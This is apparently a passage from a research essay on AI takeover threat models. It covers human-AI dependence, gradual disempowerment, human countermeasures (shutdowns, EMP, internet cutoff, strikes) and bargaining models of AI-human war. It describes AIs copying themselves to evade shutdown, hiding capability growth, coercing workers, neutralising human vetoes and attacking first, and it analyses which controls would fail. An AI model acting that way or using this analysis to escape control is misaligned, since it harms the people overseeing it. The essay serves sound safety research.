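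The number of workers an AI would need matters for takeover because it would have to win over or coerce them. Twenty million is about one in 400 people alive, too many for any plot to recruit in secret. A thousand is fewer than the staff of a large hospital. An AI would strictly need to be self-sufficient only if it planned to kill everyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work.

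### Is there a middle zone?

Bales argues that AIs would have most reason to rule people if their abilities fell within a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. AIs below this range are too weak to rule anyone, while those above it would gain little from ruling people because they can do people's work better themselves and have little to fear from them.

If AI improves fairly steadily, it should at some point pass through this range, where it can control people but not yet replace them. Bales also considers the possibility that no such range exists, because any system strong enough to control people might already be able to replace them.

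The unevenness of AI's abilities suggests that this zone exists. The newest models can break into a well-protected network, but no robot can do everything a data-centre technician does. Such a system could do people great harm while still needing them for physical work. Lee's society of workers with earpieces would be well inside the zone. But he hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and an AI that could threaten tens of millions of workers might still not get them to turn up every morning and do careful repairs. So there is probably a period in which AIs would gain a lot by ruling people but might not be able to do it unless many people cooperated.

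The upper edge of the zone is also unclear, because AIs might stop needing people well before people stopped being a threat to them. Robots could be doing all the repairs while governments still had nuclear weapons or could train a rival AI. An AI in that position would have a motive to disarm or kill people and no practical reason to keep them alive. Bales suggests that AIs far above the zone might leave people alone, especially if their goals were modest. But the danger that AIs would take the resources people live on doesn't depend on whether the AIs are in the zone.

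### The rising cost of switching off

People's dependence on AI usually grows in stages. At first, an organisation uses AI alongside its old method. Then it drops the old method to save money, and the staff who knew it leave or forget. Finally it takes on more work than the old method could have handled.

Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who read 1,000 scans a day. After some years with AI, it has five radiologists and handles 2,000 scans a day. If it had to switch the AI off, the five could read only 250 scans a day at the old pace, an eighth of the new workload. They might also have lost some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect among Polish doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients. Once they were used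 to AI, they found them in only 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

A software failure in 2024, unrelated to AI, gives some idea of what a sudden shutdown might be like. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than one per cent of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Everyone wanted those computers running again, whereas a government that switched off a hostile AI would have to keep it off.

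The same problem could arise in finance if AI came to detect fraud in payments too numerous for people to check. An electricity grid that relied on AI to balance its supply might fail if the AI stopped, leaving people without the power they needed to recover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the end of this process "irreversible entanglement" and compares it with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm.

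Armies have an extra reason to keep using AI. A hospital that goes back to human radiologists harms only its own patients, but a country that removes AI from its air defences while its rivals keep theirs may invite an attack. AIs and people also depend on the same power stations and telephone networks. A strike by the people who maintain them would stop the AIs, but the strikers' families would soon lose electricity and water.

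### Losing control without a conflict

If people came to depend on AI enough, they might lose control even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen if present trends continued, without any single great advance in AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI fills these roles better or more cheaply, institutions that keep people in those roles fall behind. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less to fear from angry workers, and could more easily pass laws that suited those companies. People might still vote and own property but have very little influence over what happened.

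Suppose a bank's staff must approve every loan that an AI recommends, and they can examine 100 a day. If the AI recommends 100 loans a day, their approval is a real check. If it recommends 10,000, they can either examine one in a hundred or approve them all without looking. A rival bank that drops the check can answer customers in seconds and will attract their business. Before long, AI controls lending without anyone having decided that it should.

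On this route, AI only has to be better value than people in the jobs that give them influence over society. It could therefore need a much smaller capability advantage than it would to win a war, although the process would take much longer.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Commanders will replace people with faster and cheaper systems, thereby removing soldiers who might refuse an order. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The paper suggests that countries might even want their enemies to keep people in control of weapons. A would-be ruler, human or AI, would also find it easier to use an army that couldn't disobey.

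*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI could bring about this result without competition, even if it cared about people's welfare. When people overrule such a system, they interfere with what it is trying to do, which gives it a reason to manage them so that they keep the right to overrule it but no longer affect what it does.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, include almost no resistance. Real societies contain unions, political parties and protesters, who can slow a technology down or change how people use it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. People may also react to what they expect, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they think it will fail.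 Fear of AI could therefore cause upheaval before AI became very powerful.

Jedlička is right that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power isn't inevitable. But strikes and boycotts work by withholding something that others need, and automation gradually removes that need, so opposition is most effective while employers and governments still depend on people. His argument also implies that open conflict is more likely, and people wouldn't necessarily win it.

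*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether people need direct control over AI if they can keep control of the things they care about. Airline passengers, for example, choose where to go without flying the plane. So people don't necessarily lose power when they hand over a job. But passengers can rely on the pilot partly because the airline needs their money and can face legal penalties. If AI no longer needed anything from people, people would have to rely on its goals or on safeguards they could still enforce.

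### How the balance shifts

In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three stages of automation. Machines reach adequacy in an industry when they can produce something, however slowly, without people. They reach parity when removing them would reduce output more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output, because people only get in the way.

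Farming hasn't reached even the first of these stages. Output would fall to nothing without people to run the tractors, and Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without machines. People and AI may come to depend on each other in a similar way. The table gives rough judgements of how her stages apply to the production and upkeep of AI.

| Stage | If people stopped maintaining AI | If people stopped using AI | Who has more leverage |
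|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy, as now | AIs would fail within hours or days | Costly disruption, but most institutions could go back to older methods | People |
| Before adequacy, with AI in most essential services | AIs would fail within days or weeks | Hospitals, payments and power grids might break down | Neither side clearly |
| Between adequacy and supremacy | AIs could continue, but more slowly | Severe shortages, and weak national defences | AIs, increasingly |
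| Supremacy | AIs would lose nothing | Possible collapse | AIs |

People have the most leverage now, before there is much proof that they will need it. In the second row, a complete break would be disastrous for both sides, so each would probably try something more limited. People might cut off a single data centre, or an AI might disable one payment system and threaten to disable more. The side better able to bear the losses would have the advantage, and a hostile AI might care very little if people had no hospitals for a month.

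People's dependence on AI is also likely to grow faster than AI's dependence on people shrinks. A company can adopt new software within months, so people could come to rely heavily on AI in a few years. AIs will need people until robots and automated factories have spread through mining, energy and chip-making. If Lee is right, people and AI could depend on each other for decades. Cotra expects AIs to match and then surpass people at AI research within about five years, and to do the same in physical production once companies have built enough robots. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely entirely on an automated army, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

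She would like researchers to map every job that keeps AI running and count how many people it still needs each year. Her own figure of tens of millions is only a guess.

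## What could people do to stop a hostile AI?

People's control of electricity, repairs and chip-making gives them leverage over AI only if they can exercise that control in an emergency. To stop a hostile AI, they could switch off the computers, cut the networks, attack the hardware, use other AIs against it, or refuse to work for it. Each method needs different preparations, and most would also hurt the people who used them.

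### Switching off data centres

The company that runs a data centre can stop an AI by ending its program, blocking its accounts, disconnecting the building from the internet or cutting the power. Ending one program takes seconds and disturbs few customers. Cutting the power also shuts down every other service in the building, but it works even if the AI has taken over the software, as long as someone can reach a switch that no computer controls.

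Shutting down an AI is much harder if it runs in many buildings. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to other servers before people reacted. Cutting the power wouldn't delete the AI, so it could start again if someone restored the electricity too soon. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), the American think tank RAND recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain their systems, and that governments help protect model weights, since the developer couldn't control a stolen copy.

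People would also have to know who they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. A key need was to identify who was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

Officials may hesitate to switch off an AI that might be hostile. Suppose that switching off a large AI provider for a week costs its customers $10 billion, and that a hostile AI would do $1 trillion of damage if nobody stopped it. A shutdown is then worth the cost whenever the chance that the AI is hostile exceeds 1 per cent. But at a 1 per cent chance, 99 out of 100 shutdowns would be needless, and an official would probably lose their job after the first. The cost of a shutdown grows as organisations rely more on AI. If it reached $100 billion, even an official who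 ignored the risk to their career should wait until the chance reached 10 per cent.

### Attacking the hardware

If the owner of a data centre couldn't or wouldn't switch it off, another government might attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such attacks could escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks against cooling or power, and finally to missiles. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

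The paper is about one country disabling another's AI project before it is finished. That is easier than stopping an AI that has already spread, because the target is large and satellites can see it. But a hostile AI that could run only in a few big data centres would be just as easy to find and attack. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also suggests that countries might agree on a joint off-switch, which would be safer than a missile because the other country might treat a missile as the start of a war.

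An attack can also drive the surviving work into hiding. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. A strike that destroyed one data centre but left copies of the AI elsewhere might have a similar result.

### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world. He assumes that this AI threatens people on a huge scale and can survive without human maintainers. He looks at three options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI.

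A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Many of the AI's computers might survive even then, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, and large computing facilities may offer similar protection. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more, which would hurt the AI but also leave people without electricity when they most needed it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the pulse is extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for being worth using.

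An internet shutdown would be less violent, but the internet has no central switch. One approach would be to make the largest network operators stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another would be to shut down the main servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and Vermeer doubts that a clever AI would depend on a system that exists mainly for human convenience. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Disabling only the busiest would slow most traffic without stopping it.

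Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet. An outage at the Canadian telecom company Rogers in July 2022 shows how hard this can be. More than 12 million customers lost phone or internet service for most of a day, card payments stopped working across the country, and some emergency calls failed. Rogers's engineers took many hours to find the cause, partly because they relied on the broken network to reach their equipment and one another.

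Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools that spread through the same computers as the rogue AI. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. Strict limits on a hunter's behaviour might make it too weak to win, but without them it might become a second rogue AI. People could, however, give their hunters whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power a little at a time. Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative but thinks they are more likely to work than his other two options.

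He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning for one together. The outlook is better than this suggests, because he deliberately chose the hardest case. He left out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres, and no AI can yet keep running without human maintainers. The most capable models also need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in buildings that governments could find. Cutting the power region by region wouldn't require 150 nuclear explosions, though it would be slow and many countries would have to agree.

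### How weaker sides have won wars

People might also try to outlast a hostile AI. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because that side usually had other commitments. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side still had at least five times its opponent's power.

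The stronger side won about 71 per cent of these wars, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950. Foreign support probably explains part of the change, since the Cold War powers armed each other's enemies.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides choose the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare, is meant to destroy its will to fight. The weaker side won 23 per cent of the time when both sides chose the same kind of strategy, and 64 per cent when they chose different kinds. An army that is looking for a decisive battle can't easily defeat guerrillas who refuse to fight one. The war drags on, and the stronger side's public or leaders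 eventually decide that it isn't worth fighting.

This explains how North Vietnam could win even though the United States still had its nuclear arsenal when it withdrew. The same method might fail against a hostile AI, which would have no voters or grieving parents to satisfy and could replace a lost copy within minutes. Guerrillas could still damage power lines and factories, but they couldn't count on the AI giving up. They would also lack the foreign sanctuaries and weapons that guerrillas have often relied on, unless some country or friendly AI remained outside the hostile AI's reach.

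A long war would help people only if they used the time to build something, such as better defences or their own AI. Prolonging the war would work better if the hostile AI depended on a human government or army, because its human partners could lose the will to fight even if the AI didn't.

### Refusing to cooperate

Unarmed resistance works partly by taking such partners away. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones.

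They think the main reason is that more people can join. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one. A large crowd usually includes relatives of soldiers and officials, and those soldiers and officials may then refuse orders. When President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent troops against his opponents in 1986, hundreds of thousands of people blocked the roads, many soldiers changed sides, and Marcos fled.

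The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works, because people may be readier to try it against a government that already looks weak. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this but couldn't rule it out. Chenoweth later found that the success rate for nonviolent campaigns had fallen below 34 per cent since 2010, although violent campaigns did much worse.

Two cases from Germany show when refusing to cooperate works. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, senior officials wouldn't carry out his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, and workers stopped cooperating. But the occupiers brought in their own staff to run the railways, while the German government printed money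 to support the strikers. As the currency collapsed, the government called off the resistance in September.

Today's AIs would stop within days if enough technicians and power workers refused to serve them. They are in the same position as Kapp, who needed Germans to obey him at once and had nobody to replace them. An AI with robots would be more like France, which had some replacements and could wait.

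Refusal also has to be more widespread when the AI needs fewer people. Suppose a hostile AI needs 1,000 technicians and 200,000 people have the right skills. If it offers ten times the usual pay and only one in a hundred accepts, it still gets 2,000. If it needs 150,000 technicians, a strike by half of the 200,000 would stop it.

A strike can trouble the consciences of soldiers who have relatives in the crowd. It could have the same effect on people who guard an AI's data centres or enforce its orders, and persuade some of them to change sides. The AI itself would have no such ties to the strikers, so a strike might do most good while the AI still ruled through human police and officials.

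### Can people build defences beforehand?

Strikes and shutdowns come after something has gone wrong, but Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* for making the world harder to attack in the first place. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which a group of AIs kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and drones. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve.

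He starts with disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne infection fourfold, he estimates. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it by a further factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together that gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would stop growing. Most other airborne diseases spread less easily and would die out faster.

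The benefit depends heavily on how many people the measures cover. If the same measures protected only the places where half of all infections happen, total spread would fall to 0.5 + 0.5/18, or about 53 per cent of its former level. Each person with measles would then infect between six and ten others. To be effective, the equipment would have to be nearly everywhere before an attack began. Installing it in offices, schools and trains around the world would take years.

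In cybersecurity, Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because developers could use AI to find every serious flaw in a program before releasing it. He accepts that attackers will find many flaws before then, especially if they have a better AI. The recent results from AISI's cyber ranges suggest that this interim period is dangerous. Hospitals and factories may also keep using old software long after developers learn to write secure programs.

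He wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to protect them from manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with an adviser that was only slightly less intelligent. Protecting everyone this way would be difficult, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough for the decisions that matter most.

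These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, and they must not all rely on the same AI. The hostile AI must be unable to break into every country's defences at once. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody sees a need for protection. Buterin argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily even under these conditions.

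Kokotajlo replied by asking who would build all this. In his scenario, nobody has the technical ability to make the loyal advisers until 2028, and by then the leading company's AIs may already be undermining anyone who tries. Rival companies have merged or gone out of business, and their AIs aren't trustworthy either. The leading AIs could openly fund many defensive projects but neglect the few that would stop them. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario year by year, and predicted that he would run into these problems.

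Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences. If the experts thought of an important one that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. He also pointed out that an AI takeover and new physical defences would both take years, so a trustworthy AI that was six months behind the leading AI might still be useful. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long, because the leading AI could think of an attack that the trustworthy one hadn't prepared for.

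Kokotajlo also said that a country could survive an attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but lose to a robot army built in the United States and China. He agreed that real events would probably be messier than the sudden massacre in his scenario, and that defences would be more useful if AI developed slowly.

His reply is convincing if the defences depend on technology that only advanced AI can produce. But people already know how to make air filters, ultraviolet lamps and manual power switches, and can install them without trusting an AI. These would also help against ordinary epidemics and accidents. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that successful defences would protect people from a superintelligence whatever its origin, including one that obeyed a hostile government or a single ambitious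 company.

### Survival and control

RAND has also studied whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the idea that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for any AI to wipe out. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to do it or count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. The table gives their findings on three routes to extinction.

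| Route | Would everyone die? | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even if all 12,000 or so warheads exploded | People are too scattered, and there are too few warheads to ruin all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Possibly, if several were combined | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Heating the climate | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with far stronger greenhouse gases | Producing enough of them without anyone stopping it |

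The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without human support. It would need this last ability because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would then have to hunt down the survivors.

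A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the survivors would be scattered over every continent, probably without electricity, and could hardly challenge an AI that controlled the remaining factories. Humanity could therefore survive as a species even after losing almost all its power.

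The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they need only break people's ability or willingness to resist. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory adds that an AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

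The Dutch figure makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already overrun much of the country, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and Germany had enough men to occupy what it had won. An AI that bombed one city but had no army or local allies might meet defiance instead of surrender.

The occupation after the surrender supports the Observatory's argument better. Most Dutch officials stayed in their jobs, and the occupiers used the country's population registers and police to find the people they wanted to kill. Workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 to protest the persecution of Jews, but German forces crushed the strike within two days. By the end of the war the Nazis had murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people.

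People live all over the Earth, but the institutions they use to act together are concentrated in far fewer places. A hostile AI that controlled the capitals, the banks, the main armies and the communications between them could leave most villages alone. Food stores and remote settlements would help people survive, but to remove the AI they would also need some governments, armed forces and networks that it had never controlled.

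## Would a stronger AI have reason to fight?

An AI strong enough to seize those institutions might still do better by bargaining. A war would destroy power stations, factories and computers that both sides could use, and the AI might lose. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon reasons that because war between humans harms both sides, there should nearly always be some settlement that both governments would prefer. He asks what stops them from reaching one before they fight.

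Goldstein applied Fearon's bargaining model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025). He considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with ours, and can organise themselves well enough to fight. He thinks there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally.

### Why a deal should exist

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 100, and the winner of a war would take everything. War would cost each side 10, and both sides think the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning. On average, fighting would bring

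AI: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

people: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

Of the 100 units at stake, the AI would take any share above 50 rather than fight, and people would take any share above 30. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 than with a war. That range is 20 units wide because the two sides would together lose 20 units by fighting.

More generally, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning, and *a* and *h* are the costs of war to the AI and to humanity, both sides prefer a deal when

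100p − a < AI's share < 100p + h

The width of this range is *a* + *h*, whatever the AI's chance of winning. A stronger AI can demand a larger share, but its strength alone doesn't rule out a deal. Goldstein instead subtracts the cost of war from the total being divided, with similar results. If the same war destroyed a fifth of the 100, the AI could expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 and people 0.4 × 80 = 32, so both would do better than war with any deal that gave the AI between 48 and 68.

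Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling with everything it has, and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. A hostile AI might well be a gambler. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that some agreement is better than fighting even for gamblers, or when the prize can't be divided. For example, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. The loser, though, would have little reason to hand over the prize.

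### Disagreement about who would win

No deal is possible if the two sides disagree enough about their strength. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 85 per cent, while people put it at 55 per cent. The AI expects 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 75 from a war and won't accept less. People expect 0.45 × 100 − 10 = 35, so they will concede at most 65, which is less than the AI demands. Their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, while they would lose only 20 between them by fighting. If the estimates differed by 15 points, a deal would still be possible.

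Fearon argues that talking often fails to correct a side that has misjudged its chances in a war, because each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and can gain by bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger than they thought, and a full explanation might have given away its plans. An AI that had found a way into a country's air-defence network would have the same problem, because engineers would close the gap if the AI proved to the government that it could get in.

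Goldstein expects disagreement to be worse between AIs and people. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and developers know little about how their systems reach decisions. This uncertainty wouldn't cause a war if both sides were unsure in the same way. But AIs may weigh evidence differently from people, and many people may be overconfident. Some may treat victory as certain because they refuse to believe that an AI could be a real opponent. In the example, people who were certain of victory would concede at most 10.

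But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain made one concession after another in the 1930s, while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It went to war after becoming more confident that it couldn't accept any terms that would satisfy him. People who came to understand an AI's goals might also decide that they couldn't tolerate any settlement with it.

### When the AI is getting stronger

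Now suppose both sides agree the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and expect this to rise to 95 per cent. People can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting now. After the shift, the AI would expect 95 − 10 = 85 from a war, so it would leave people 15 at most. It might leave them nothing, since a war would by then be even worse for them (5 − 10 = −5).

People therefore have a reason to strike first. Both sides would prefer a lasting deal that gave people, say, 40, but people couldn't hold the AI to the deal once it was stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Goldstein adds that the rising side may foresee this and attack first. An AI might also hide how quickly it was improving, which would make disagreements about strength more likely.

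This comparison ignores whatever people would receive before the shift. In Fearon's full model, the rising side can make concessions while it is still weak. Suppose the 100 arrives in ten equal yearly instalments, and the AI lets people have all of them until the shift and none afterwards. If the shift comes after one year, people get only 10, so fighting at once is still better for them. If it comes after four years, they get 40, so waiting is better for them. The AI then gets 60, which is more than it could expect from a war now.

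The danger is therefore greatest when a large shift in power is imminent. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts cause several kinds of war that scholars usually treat separately. Goldstein thinks AI could easily produce such shifts. Developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs.

A rising side can reduce the danger by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that European powers which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. But he also describes how a concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, supposedly to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in disputes over whether an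 AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch, since each concession would change who could win the next dispute.

Humans could usually strike first against today's AIs just by switching off some servers that a company owns. The argument for a preventive war becomes relevant once an AI can resist being switched off, or can expect to be able to soon.

The advantage of surprise can make peace unstable even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 per cent if people did. It would want at least 65 in return for not attacking, while people would concede at most 55. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, because the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks they make war more likely by narrowing the range of possible deals. Surprise may be especially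 useful in cyberattacks, which often depend on flaws that defenders haven't noticed.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, is mainly about how far a war would go. He imagines each side choosing between limited and total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

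If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q)

which means that *q* must be more than one half. In human wars, focal points of the kind Schelling described help to create that confidence. Armies may stop at a river or a border, and they avoid nuclear weapons partly because they expect their enemies to do the same. Each side also has cities and civilians, so it can answer an attack in kind. AIs may have neither. Any copy might be able to fight, and a data centre may stand in the middle of a human city, where people couldn't bomb it without killing their own civilians.

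This argument is less convincing than the one about growing strength. AIs and people could discuss limits. Fearon, considering a similar game about who attacks first, doubts that two governments able to communicate would fail to coordinate. Data centres are about as conspicuous as cities, and an AI would have good reason to want them spared. But the two sides would have no tradition to rely on, and might have to agree on rules during the fighting.

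### Goldstein's proposals

To reduce disagreement about strength, Goldstein wants better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AIs reach decisions, and war games that include AI. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he suggests limiting how fast AI improves and restricting AIs' ability to improve other AIs.

His proposals for focal points are more unusual. People could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any war would centre on its borders. He also adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish "price lists" for acts of war. A list for AIs might match each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

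Other proposals would make peace more valuable or rebellion harder. If AIs had property and contract rights, they could trade with people, and would lose that trade in a war. Another proposal is to let AIs take part in existing democracies or have a democratic state of their own, since many scholars think democracies almost never fight one another. Developers could also give AIs very different designs, which might make it harder for them to unite against people.

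Some of these measures could work against one another. Better tests make war less likely when the two sides disagree about their relative strength, but a preventive war can start because both sides agree that the balance is shifting. If accurate tests showed that an AI's chance of winning would soon reach 95 per cent, people would have a stronger reason to attack before then. Giving AIs property, votes and territory would mean they had more to lose in a war, but it would also make them stronger. A cap on AI progress avoids both problems, though competing companies and countries would be tempted to break it.

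### Why a very large gap changes the bargain

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares them to humans who step on ant-hills, because conflict costs the stronger side less and less as the gap in power grows. In the worked example, the most that people could get before the AI preferred war is

100(1 − p) + a

The first term reflects people's chance of winning, and the second represents the losses the AI would suffer in a war. Both shrink as the AI gets stronger.

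| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that people could get |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 |
| 95% | 10 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A deal still exists in the bottom row, because people would do even worse in a war. But the deal would be little better than surrender. If feeding everyone took 5 of the 100, a settlement worth 2 would leave many people to starve.

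However, this model measures the cost of war relative to what the winner would gain. Fearon notes that a side with little to gain has a high cost in this sense, even if it expects little damage. This supports Bales's suggestion that force might not be worthwhile for AIs that could settle the galaxy and do without human workers, because they would gain little from it. But an AI still on Earth would need the planet's energy and metals to build machines that could leave, so human resources might be most valuable to it early on.

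### Would AIs rather trade?

Matthew Barnett, who criticised Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors, expects even AIs with goals unlike ours to prefer trade. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that they will seek legal rights, take jobs and exchange their work for property rather than overthrow institutions by force. He defended this view in comments on Leong's (2024) online post of Leonard Dung's paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argued that economic models of war don't assume that the two sides are equally strong or have the same values. He thinks powerful groups mostly leave weaker ones alone because war is expensive, and he expects the same of AIs.

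The table suggests that he is right that a deal would exist, but that his argument doesn't guarantee a good one. He more or less expects a future in which people receive less than 1 per cent of world income but live well, and he finds that acceptable. They could live well on that share if the economy grew enough. If it grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times as large as the whole world economy is now. People would still have lost most of their influence over the future, which Bales would call disenfranchisement.

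*AGI & War* objects to the comparison with human wars because most of today's economic value comes from people's work, so an attacker who kills the population destroys most of what it might have won. AI could change that by doing the work itself, but only after robots replaced the technicians and miners it depends on.

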